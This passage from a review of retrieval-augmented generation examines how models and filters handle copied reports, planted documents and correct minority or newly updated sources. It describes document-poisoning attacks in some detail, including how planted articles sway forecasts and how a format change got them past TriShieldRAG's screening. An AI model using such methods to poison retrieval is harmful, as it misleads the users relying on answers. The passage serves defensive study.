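Bara proves that no rule that reads only the reports can reliably tell copies from independent confirmation, since two people who check the same fact may write the same sentence. This extends the argument about the two identical sets of fire-exit documents, which concerned whether one document is true, to the question of whether several are independent.

Bara tested the consequences with more than 20,000 calls to a language model that wrote reports on synthetic documents. One method of combining the reports treated them all as independent. The share of its estimated ranges that contained the true value fell from 94% to 26% as the number of reports from a single document rose from 1 to 32. The problem disappeared when each report had its own document, but a tool for removing duplicates didn't solve it. The number of groups the tool found changed by 1.4 on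 average when the reports presented their evidence differently, but by only 0.04 when the number of true origins quadrupled.

### A rule that can favour the minority

The psychologist Dražen Prelec and colleagues published a voting rule in 2017 that can pick out the correct answer even when only a minority gives it. Each person gives an answer and predicts how many others will agree. The rule then selects the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that was more popular than people predicted.

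In their best-known example, they ask people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people wrongly say yes and expect most others to agree. Those who know the capital is Harrisburg also tend to know that many people would say Philadelphia. Suppose 65% say yes, but people predict on average that 80% will. "No" gets 35% of the votes, more than the expected 20%, so the rule chooses it. In their tests, the rule made about a fifth fewer errors than a simple majority vote.

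The rule needs many honest respondents who have similar background beliefs and draw sensible conclusions about what others think. Documents don't come with predictions, but some contain something similar. The fire-exit amendment mentions that earlier guidance gave 80 centimetres, while the old pages don't mention 90 at all. Suppose a system treats the four old pages as predicting that all the documents give 80, and the amendment as predicting that four in five do. The average prediction for 80 is then 96%, but its actual share is 80%, so 90 is surprisingly popular and the rule selects it.

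The rule would also favor a forged update that mentions the figure it claims to replace. With five documents and no assurance that their authors are honest, one forger could override four accurate pages.

### How language models count copies

Copies are common in the news. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, sampled 200,000 English articles from 2017 to 2019 and linked 18.9% of them to a near-copy at another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because the sample left out most of the archive, including many of the matching copies. Of the 150 linked pairs they labelled, 52 were the same news-agency story, 40 came from outlets with the same owner, and 27 were false matches. Most of the rest were syndicated articles and press releases.

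They then tested whether language models treat copies as confirmation. Four models judged 80 false claims about invented people, with reports from invented outlets, so they could not rely on their training. The table shows the percentage of these claims that each model accepted as true.

| Model | One report | Three identical copies | Three different wordings | Three copies, with a note that they share one source |
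|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6 | 71 | 34 | 74 |
| phi4 14B | 21 | 90 | 97 | 82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93 | 100 | 100 | 79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64 | 76 | 100 | 0 |

Adding two reprints of a report switched the smaller models from mostly rejecting its claim to mostly accepting it. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave less weight to exact copies than to reworded reports, but rewording doesn't make a report independent. When Metales and colleagues let Gemini answer "unsure", it accepted 11% of the claims after one report, 59% after three copies and all of them after three differently worded versions.

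The models accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates as false ones, so repetition made both more likely to be accepted. With the note about a common source, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted none of the false claims, fewer than after a single report with no note, and it also rejected every true claim. It seems to have treated the note as a warning rather than as a reason to count the reports more carefully.

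The pattern holds on real web pages. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, built the GroupQA test set from 1,635 contentious yes-or-no questions and 15,058 passages. For 200 of the questions, Naphade gave each model up to ten passages that opposed its initial answer, using either different passages or paraphrases of a single passage.

| Model | Changed its answer after different passages | After paraphrases of one passage |
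|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 63.7% | 75.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.9% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 73.7% |

One or two different passages persuaded the Llama model more often than one or two paraphrases did. Paraphrases became more persuasive only as the sets grew. When the prompt already contained a passage on each side, repetition had less effect, and different passages influenced the Llama model more than paraphrases did. This is a reason to leave a dissenting document in the prompt. However, the questions were contentious and had no answer key, so the test can't show whether the changed answers were worse.

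A single planted article can have most of the effect of many, so repetition isn't always the main problem. In *The Corroboration Illusion*, one planted article moved 56% of eligible forecasts to the attacker's side of 50%, and ten moved 89%. Part of the effect came from adding any relevant text, since five balanced articles moved 30% of the forecasts in the same direction. Crediting the planted articles to major news agencies, obscure websites or familiar outlets made practically no difference.

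### What models do when they know who copied whom

A model may give copied reports the wrong weight because it can't combine dependent evidence, or because its input doesn't show which reports are dependent. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) separates these explanations using puzzles with exact answers. Each puzzle has two sources with three reports each, and every report has a 65% chance of being right. The prompt states how closely reports from the same source depend on each other, so a short program can calculate the correct probability and compare it with the model's answer.

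Three agreeing reports from one source should count as three independent reports if their errors are independent, and as one if they are pure copies. At two levels of dependence in between, they should count as 1.70 and 1.27 independent reports. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol matched these weights almost exactly. Claude Haiku 5.5 gave three pure copies the weight of about 2.9 independent reports, while GPT-6 Luna gave partly dependent reports too little weight. The best models can therefore weight reports correctly when the prompt states how dependent they are, but retrieved documents almost never include that information.

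Shao and colleagues also tested a common remedy, an instruction to use one report from each source and ignore the others. For Haiku, the instruction reduced the average squared error by 0.030 when the reports were pure copies and raised it by 0.030 when their errors were independent. Opus and Sol followed the instruction almost perfectly, and it raised their squared error by 0.044 when the errors were independent. Counting only one report from each source can discard real evidence, because two reporters at one newspaper may each have gone to look at the bridge.

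Language models can give documents too much credit even when they recognise that the documents share an origin. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) found this with papers that medical reviewers would treat as one study because they come from the same clinical trial. Models may also rely on unchecked source labels. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a claimed source changes how much weight models give a piece of evidence, even when nothing in the prompt authenticates the source.

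### Why three models agreed on the wrong answer

TriShieldRAG, the defence by Mohanty and colleagues, relies on agreement twice. After a first layer has screened individual documents, a second gives each document a trust score:

0.45 × provenance + 0.35 × consistency + 0.20 × relevance.

The system scores each document's consistency, which is the share of its words that also occur in the rest of the retrieved set, and drops any document that scores below 0.35. Claude, Mistral Small and Llama 3.2 then answer from the remaining documents, and the system accepts an answer that at least two of the models give.

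Mohanty and colleagues expected genuine documents to have the higher consistency scores until planted ones made up half of the retrieved set. They measured the point at which the order reverses on three collections:

- 0.214 on Natural Questions;
- 0.251 on HotpotQA;
- 0.558 on MS-MARCO.

On Natural Questions, one planted document in five is just below the limit and two in five are well above it. This is because planted passages all argue for one claim and share much of their vocabulary, while genuine pages on a subject use more varied words. MS-MARCO's web snippets contain a lot of repeated boilerplate, so its genuine documents resemble one another more. Mohanty and colleagues tried to turn this into a formula, but withdrew it after it failed to predict the MS-MARCO figure. An operator would therefore have to measure the limit on each collection. The honest-majority assumption is too generous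 for this kind of score, because a group of similar documents can dominate the vocabulary well before it makes up most of the documents.

The next test bypassed the first layer and controlled how many of the five retrieved documents were planted. It used 100 questions from Natural Questions.

| Planted documents | Attack success rate | Average agreement among the models | Questions on which the system discarded a genuine document |
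|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.94 | 11 |
| 1 | 13% | 0.92 | 6 |
| 2 | 42% | 0.90 | 1 |
| 3 | 60% | 0.84 | 0 |
| 4 | 81% | 0.84 | 0 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.96 | 0 |

The models agreed most when their answers were almost always wrong. They came from three companies and were trained differently, but all were given the same five documents, so their agreement mostly measured whether those documents were consistent with each other. On some questions, the two smaller models outvoted Claude when it had given the correct answer or pointed out the contradiction.

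The losses of genuine documents run the other way and were greatest with no attack at all. The system drops its least trusted documents even when the models differ only in wording, and with nothing planted, those documents are all genuine. (Mohanty and colleagues also blame this step for deleting genuine documents under heavy attack, which is hard to square with the zeros in their own table.)

In the full system, a small change to the format of the planted documents got them all past the first layer. The attack then succeeded on 62% of Natural Questions queries with the defence and 56% without it. On HotpotQA, the figures were 85% and 86%. The defence did this badly even though every planted document had been labelled as untrusted for the test, which a real operator couldn't do.

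The trust score can protect correct outliers. A document with full marks for provenance scores at least 0.45, so the second layer can't drop it however much it differs from the rest. Without full marks for provenance, the outcome depends on vocabulary. A fire-exit amendment that repeats the old text and changes one number would score well on consistency, while a first report written in unusual words would score badly.

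### When most of the evidence points the wrong way

*Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* tested majority voting on real disagreements. Its test set, CONFACT, contains 611 claims (125 true and 486 false) for which Google returned both supporting and opposing pages. People confirmed the conflict for 287 of the 611 claims (51 true and 236 false).

Three open models answered from five selected paragraphs, one at a time, and the most common answer became the verdict. This verdict was right for about 80% of the full set and 83% of the smaller one, but a system that called every claim false would score 80% and 82%. The paper also reports macro-F1, which gives true and false claims equal weight. Majority voting scored only 46 and 49 out of 100 on this measure. On the smaller set, those scores imply that it recognised only 2 of the 51 true claims. When the same models read all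 the paragraphs together and answered directly, they got a macro-F1 of 64 to 68 on that set.

The paper attributes the low score to claims for which most of the retrieved evidence is misleading, because a vote then amplifies the error. That surely explains some of the failures, but probably not a failure on 49 of 51 true claims. A model that reads a single paragraph may also answer "no" whenever the paragraph doesn't confirm the claim, and a few such paragraphs are enough to outvote the one that does. A correct minority can therefore lose whether the other paragraphs are misleading or just lack the answer.

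The paper then added background on each publisher, such as its record for accuracy, at different stages. Giving the model this background along with the paragraphs helped most. With a prompt to reason step by step, Mistral's macro-F1 on the smaller set rose from 68.0 to 72.4. The paper's text mentions a ten-point gain for Llama 3.1, but its table shows a gain of at most about four points when the prompting method stayed the same.

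Using the background to rank paragraphs often lowered the scores. On the smaller set, Qwen-2's score fell from 67.8 to 61.7, because a reputable publisher's page doesn't always answer the question. Removing the least credible sources before ranking changed little and, according to the paper, can delete the evidence needed to recognise a false claim. It therefore seems safer to give the model publisher information to consider than to remove pages because of it.

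### Deduplication, counting origins and isolated reading

**Deduplication** keeps one document from each group of copies, which usually does little harm. *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues, 2026) tested small models on questions about invented events. Extra copies and paraphrases of a useful document didn't significantly improve the models' answers, but adding documents from other genres, such as a blog post alongside a news report, improved correctness by 17% to 47%.

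Metales and colleagues measured the protection in a simulated stream of news. They used a detector to link copies into chains, then applied each rule to accept or reject claims. Half of the true claims each came from a single chain. Each false claim came from ten verbatim copies of a report, ten reworded copies, or two sources that colluded without copying. The table shows the percentage of claims accepted.

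| Rule | True claims | False, copied | False, reworded | False, colluding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any three reports | 25 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Two separate chains | 50 | 57 | 100 | 100 |
| phi4 reads every report | 51 | 57 | 67 | 60 |
| phi4 reads one report per chain | 50 | 33 | 67 | 60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reads every report | 85 | 75 | 80 | 69 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reads one report per chain | 84 | 65 | 80 | 69 |

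Showing the model one report per chain cut the copied falsehoods and lost almost no true claims. Reworded copies still got through because the detector compared wording. A second detector checked whether an article contained names, figures or quotations that an earlier one lacked. It caught 91% of phi4's rewrites and wrongly linked 1 of 100 pairs of independent reports, but it detected only 17% of the pairs in which journalists had worked from the same source.

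This second detector could cause a correct outlier to be deleted if an operator applied it carelessly. It links two articles when less than 40% of the later one's names, figures and quotations are new. An amendment to a fire-exit rule that repeats the old page and changes only the width and the date might fall below that limit. A system that keeps the earliest article in each chain would then keep the old rule and delete the amendment as a copy. The operator can avoid this by merging only documents that make the same claim.

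Deduplication helps the amendment when the four old pages are copies of one another, because it leaves only one old page against the amendment. If four people wrote the pages separately from the old regulation, the texts differ, so deduplication keeps all four and the amendment is still outnumbered four to one.

**Counting origins** would also correct that. The four pages come from the old edition and the fifth comes from the amendment, so the system would have two official texts and their dates to consider. This protects a correct minority better than the other repairs, but it requires records of where each document's information came from, which can't be derived from the text alone.

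Counting independent origins protects the minority only if the system uses the count to discount a majority. If the system instead requires a minimum count before it accepts a claim, it shuts the minority out. In the simulation, the rule that required two independent origins rejected every true claim that had only one. When 80% of true claims had a single origin, the rule accepted only 22% of all true claims but more than 40% of the copied falsehoods. Attackers can also send more copies until the detector misses one and counts it as a second origin.

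**Isolated reading**, in which the model answers from each document separately, is mainly a defense against attackers. *The Corroboration Illusion* made one forecast per article, plus one with no articles, and took the median. With this method, one planted article reversed 18% of forecasts, down from 56% and close to the roughly 12% that change when the forecasts are simply re-run. Five planted articles still reversed 52%, down from 74%, because they often outnumbered the genuine ones. The method also made forecasts more accurate when no articles were planted.

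But a median, like RobustRAG's vote, discards a lone article's answer whether it is false or true. Reading each document separately protects a correct minority only if the next step keeps the minority's answer, as a debate among agents can, or responds to it by checking the regulator's website.

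## Which correct documents lose most, and does the loss last?

A filter's false positive rate doesn't show whether the correct documents it loses are mainly specialist pages, minority opinions or new facts, or how long they stay lost. Some evidence comes from retrieval systems, and some comes from filters that use similar signals for a different purpose, selecting training data for language models.

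### Specialist words, code and small languages

Perplexity filters put technical pages at risk because rare terms are hard to predict. In *Adversarial Decoding*, Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov (2024) chose cut-offs that caught 80% of planted texts and applied them to genuine documents from MS-MARCO. The filter removed 13.3% or 16.7% of these, depending on the attack. Both rates are multiples of one thirtieth, so the sample may have been only 30 documents. With cut-offs chosen the same way, the filter flagged at least 99% of ordinary user prompts. This may be because short texts give a model little context for its predictions, so the filter could also flag a two-line official notice.

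Genuine text varies far more in predictability than planted text. In *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026), genuine documents from Natural Questions had an average perplexity of 29 with a standard deviation of 101, while planted ones averaged 12.2 with a standard deviation of 2.1. A standard deviation so far above the average means a few genuine pages are extremely hard to predict. A filter that removes unpredictable text removes those pages and leaves the planted ones. On the financial texts of FiQA, planted documents were also more predictable than genuine ones, but removing the most predictable text would have penalised some of the most reliable genuine passages.

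A cut-off lenient enough to spare unusual pages makes the filter useless, as in the earlier test by Kumar and Sahaym. Jung and colleagues set their cut-off at the highest perplexity of any genuine document retrieved for HotpotQA, which was roughly 20,000 if they used natural logarithms. With this method, one very odd page can set the cut-off for a whole collection. By design, the filter removed no genuine documents, but it was ineffective against their attack.

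Filters may also learn to reject a whole genre of documents. Kumar and Sahaym found that at least 8 of the 21 published tests they reviewed used planted passages that repeat the user's question word for word. A filter tuned on those tests might also remove genuine lists of frequently asked questions, which do the same.

A test on training data is more reassuring about technical terms. In *Prior-Based Noisy Text Data Filtering*, Seo, Kim and colleagues (2025) built a filter that measures how common a text's words are across the collection and discards the texts furthest from the median. They inserted invented terms such as "prosecromeda" into 1,000 passages of 512 tokens (roughly 380 words).

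| Rare terms added | Passages filtered out |
|---|---|
| 6 | 0% |
| 7 | 2% |
| 8 | 9% |
| 9 | 33% |

They write that seven terms were enough to lose about 10% of the passages, but their table shows eight. They also found that a Wikipedia article's title appears an average of 1.09 times in a passage of this length, and they conclude that the filter handles rare terminology well. This comparison favours the filter, because a page on drug interactions may contain dozens of different rare names besides its title. The test also began with unusually typical passages, and a page already near the cut-off would need fewer rare terms to cross it.

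The same study shows that a filter can raise a model's average score while making it worse at some tasks. Seo and colleagues trained language models on filtered collections and scored them on 20 benchmarks, with 0 equal to guessing. For the larger model, a perplexity filter raised the average from 5.8 to 8.2 but cut the score on code, mathematics and similar tasks from 13.2 to 7.9. With their own filter, the model scored 11.1 on those tasks. Adding more code to the sample from which the filter learned word frequencies raised that score to 12.2 and slightly raised the overall average. An operator could similarly train a poison filter to recognize normal text using specialist pages as well as general ones.

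Languages that were scarce in the collection fared worse than rare terms. Seo and colleagues mixed Turkish text into an English collection and flagged the 10% of all texts with the most unusual word frequencies. When there was 1% as much Turkish as English, the filter flagged half of the Turkish texts. It flagged 28% when there was 5% as much, and 13% when the amounts were equal. At the 1% level, it flagged nearly all Chinese text. They count this as an advantage, since a model can't learn a language from a few scattered pages. In retrieval it would be a serious fault, because a collection's only Turkish page may be the only one that answers a question about a Turkish building rule.

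Tests of security filters can miss the loss of correct pages in small languages because they include so few of them. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark for detecting malicious instructions hidden in web pages, has 29,999 English pages, three in Amharic and one in Lao. Its test portion has one Amharic page and no Lao pages, too few to calculate a useful false positive rate for either language.

Documents written in some dialects are also at risk. According to *Data Caricatures* (2025), an older block list for the training collection C4 removed a disproportionate amount of text in African American Language. The study also compared the scores that 16 newer filters gave to equal samples of web text in African American-aligned and White-aligned English. The operator of a poison filter could run the same comparison for any dialect or language its users write in.

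### Opinions that few people share

Consensus filters treat a question as having one right answer. Agrawal, Nakkiran and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation Must Move Beyond Factual Grounding to Represent Diverse Opinions*, argue that nearly all work on RAG does the same. Of the 36 benchmarks they surveyed, only one tests whether a system can summarize a range of opinions. They write that when a user asks for the US corporate tax rate, more evidence should narrow the possible answers to one. When a user asks what small business owners think of tax policy, the disagreement is part of the answer, and more evidence should show more accurately how opinions divide. A system designed for questions with a single answer will treat the minority opinion as noise.

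Minority opinions can disappear before any filter runs. *WARP* (Thakur, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026), also from Amazon, measured this with 156 questions about online selling, hotels and cars. It placed each review on a scale from −30 to +30 and compared the mix of opinions in the retrieved documents with the mix in the whole collection. The error is the least movement needed to turn one mix into the other, calculated as the share of reviews moved times the distance they move. Suppose 60% of a hotel's reviews score +20 and 40% score −20, but the system retrieves four reviews at +20 and one at −20. A fifth of the retrieved reviews would have to move 40 points, so the error is 0.2 × 40 = 8.

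WARP picks documents that reduce this error. The table shows the version that Thakur and colleagues recommend for each collection, with 20 documents per question.

| Collection | Error with ordinary ranking | Error with WARP | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon seller forums | 10.3 | 5.9 | 43% |
| Yelp hotel reviews | 13.6 | 2.8 | 80% |
| Car reviews | 13.3 | 4.1 | 69% |

Underrepresented minority opinions don't explain all of the original error. Only 27% to 43% of the documents that ordinary ranking returned were about the right subject, and on Yelp, discarding the others cut the error by 46% before WARP did any balancing. The measure also ignores direction, so a sample with too many complaints scores as badly as one with too few. The results show clearly that ordinary ranking misreports the balance of opinion, but they are weaker evidence that it usually underrepresents the minority.

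Language models had set both the scores and the target, which could have made the method look better than it was. Thakur and colleagues therefore checked the Yelp result against guests' star ratings and still found a reduction of at least 47%. The improvement was often too small to notice in the final answers. When systems answered from five documents each, a panel of five language models preferred the answers based on WARP's selection in 51 cases, preferred those based on ordinary ranking in 8, and judged 97 to be ties.

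Representing opinions in proportion is different from covering all of them. Suppose 4% of a hotel's guests report bedbugs. A system that selects five reviews in proportion will usually include none of these reports. A system that covers every view will include one, and the reader may think that a fifth of the guests found bedbugs. Agrawal and colleagues favour proportions, partly so that fringe views don't get equal space. *DIVERGE* (Hu, Tandon and Arora, 2026) aims for coverage, as does LMVU, which selects documents for the viewpoints they add.

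The choice affects which method looks better. When Thakur and colleagues asked the judges whether an answer reflected how common each view was, WARP led by eight percentage points over a rival that simply spreads its choices across the scale. When they asked only whether the answer mentioned every view, the lead disappeared. An answer can satisfy both standards by mentioning the bedbugs and giving the 4%.

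Hu and colleagues found that retrieving a wider range of documents didn't reliably make the answers more varied, because the models kept returning to the same few ideas. Their system keeps a list of the viewpoints it has already used and searches for one that is missing. This roughly doubled the variety of its answers with little loss of quality.

Neither standard suits a disputed fact. If four of five pages give an outdated fire-exit width of 80 centimetres, an answer that reflects those proportions describes the pages accurately but misleads the builder. A complaint about noise can be valid even if six other guests were satisfied, whereas an amended width replaces the old one. A system therefore has to decide whether a question is about opinion or fact before it can treat a minority fairly. WARP measures ranking, so any further loss from a poison filter is an inference. That inference is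 fairly safe for consensus filters, because a majority vote on whether the hotel is quiet would discard the 40% who complained.

### New facts among outdated pages

Benchmarks of superseded documents show how easily an old fact displaces a new one. In *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) compared monthly versions of Wikipedia and wrote 96,124 questions whose answers had changed. In one test on 10,000 of them, they gave each model a passage with the current answer and two irrelevant passages, then added one outdated passage. Every passage had a date, and the model was instructed to prefer recent information. Results are percentages, and in the remaining cases the model gave no definite answer.

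| Model | Correct, none outdated | Correct, one outdated | Wrong, none outdated | Wrong, one outdated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.0 | 80.8 | 4.3 | 14.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89.4 | 68.5 | 4.9 | 19.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 77.2 | 53.7 | 4.1 | 19.9 |

Adding one outdated passage at least tripled the rate of wrong answers, even though the current passage was present and had a later date. Listing the newest passage first helped the largest model but badly hurt Qwen. The outdated passages came from earlier versions of the same articles, so they closely resembled the current ones. Old pages on the open web are more varied and might be easier or harder to recognise.

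A newer benchmark, *FRESCO* (An, Lee and colleagues, 2026), tests re-rankers, which reorder passages before the answering model reads them. An and colleagues gave 19 re-rankers questions about changing facts, each with one up-to-date passage that answered it and 50 wrong ones. Of the wrong passages ranked above the right one, 84% to 98% were outdated, and the rest were current but didn't contain the answer. They see a strong bias towards older, more detailed text. Whether the figures show such a bias depends on how many of the 50 wrong passages were outdated. If 90% were, an unbiased re-ranker would also produce a figure of about 90%.

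Favouring recent documents can also push correct ones down the rankings. When Ouyang and colleagues weighted search results by date, the chance that the top five contained an outdated document fell from 88% to 50%, but the chance of a current one also fell, from 87% to 70%. In tests by An and colleagues, one date-aware method raised the ranking score on changing facts from 62 to 78 out of 100 but cut it on unchanging facts from 61 to 40. They had given the passages about unchanging facts random dates, so preferring recent ones was bound to lower that score. With a better-worded instruction, the re-ranker scored 79 on changing facts and 59 on unchanging ones, so most of this loss seems avoidable.

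The newest page can also be false. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a set of invented company policies, each with four successive versions. Some policies also have a recent chat message that gives a wrong figure, and 18 of the 138 questions test whether the system is misled by it. Dates are easiest to use for regulations. *TimelyRAG* (2026) notes that regulations often state when an amendment takes effect, while many other documents give no such date.

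HoH and FRESCO measure what happens to new facts without a poison filter. A consensus filter would presumably add to the loss.

### Twenty old pages and one new page a day

How long a loss lasts depends on the signal the filter uses. An outlier filter removes a specialist page because of its wording, which doesn't change, so the page stays out until someone adjusts the filter. A consensus filter lets a new fact through once enough other pages repeat it. One knowledge check removed major news at a high rate, but other pages often repeat such news within minutes. They may take much longer to repeat new rules and technical standards.

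Suppose 20 pages give the required fire-exit width as 80 centimetres. The regulator raises it to 90, and one page with the new figure appears each day. A filter that accepts the figure given by the most pages would first accept the change on day 21, when the new pages outnumber the old ones. The delay mainly affects honest publishers, since an attacker could publish 21 false pages in an afternoon.

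Most systems read only a few pages at a time. If a system retrieves five of these pages at random and follows the majority, its answers shift gradually to the new width.

| Day | Pages with the new width | Chance that the user gets it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 of 25 | 4% |
| 10 | 10 of 30 | 19% |
| 20 | 20 of 40 | 50% |
| 30 | 30 of 50 | 69% |
| 40 | 40 of 60 | 80% |

Forty days after the change, one user in five still gets the old rule. Real retrieval isn't random, so a search engine that ranks the regulator's page first would shorten the delay if the filter kept that page.

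The change also comes sooner if people correct old pages. If the owners of the 20 pages update one a day and nobody writes new ones, the new width has a majority on day 11. An allowlist that included the regulator could admit the amendment on day 1, and so could a system that compared the two official texts and their effective dates.

It comes later if some new pages repeat the old figure. Suppose a share s of the people who write about fire exits copy the width from an AI answer, which still says 80. After n days there are, on average, (1 − s) × n pages with the new width and 20 + s × n with the old one. The new width has a majority when

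n > 20 / (1 − 2s).

- If a quarter of the writers copy the AI answer, that happens on day 41.
- If 40% do, it happens on day 101.
- If half or more do, it never happens.

### Do filters entrench what is already common?

A page that a filter removes once may be more likely to be removed again. It gets fewer readers, so fewer people cite or link to it, and it then ranks lower and has less corroboration the next time the filter runs. Meanwhile, machine-written summaries repeat the majority's claim, and some are published on the web as new documents. Agrawal and colleagues warn of echo chambers and the erasure of minority voices.

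Some evidence supports parts of this loop. Hu and colleagues cite research in which language models wrote less varied text than people do, and other work raising the concern that reading such text makes people think more alike. The simulation of source scores described earlier shows how a system can lock sources out, but the researchers programmed the feedback themselves.

None of these studies tests the whole loop. Agrawal and colleagues treat opinions as fixed. Thakur and colleagues used stored reviews and say they didn't address change over time. HoH tracks facts as they change but doesn't test whether retrieval systems slow the spread of the new ones. Entrenchment remains a plausible hypothesis until a study tracks the same pages for months, with and without a filter.

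The effect may also be weaker than this. A filter hides a page from one system's answers but leaves it on the web, where other people can find and cite it. Builders hear about new rules from inspectors and trade magazines, so few of them may copy an outdated AI answer. Copying is probably more common on subjects that people learn about mainly from AI. The effect may also depend on the filter. CleanBase removes groups of very similar documents, so it might delete repeated summaries before they become the majority.

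An operator could measure the delay by running two copies of a system, one with the filter and one without, and asking both the same questions every day after a known correction. The delay is the number of days between the two copies changing their answers. Testing for entrenchment would take longer. A large search service could hide a random half of several hundred genuine corrections from its written answers for a few weeks, then count how many other sites cited each correction over the following year. It would have to choose corrections that are safe to hide, so it couldn't use corrections to fire-exit widths.
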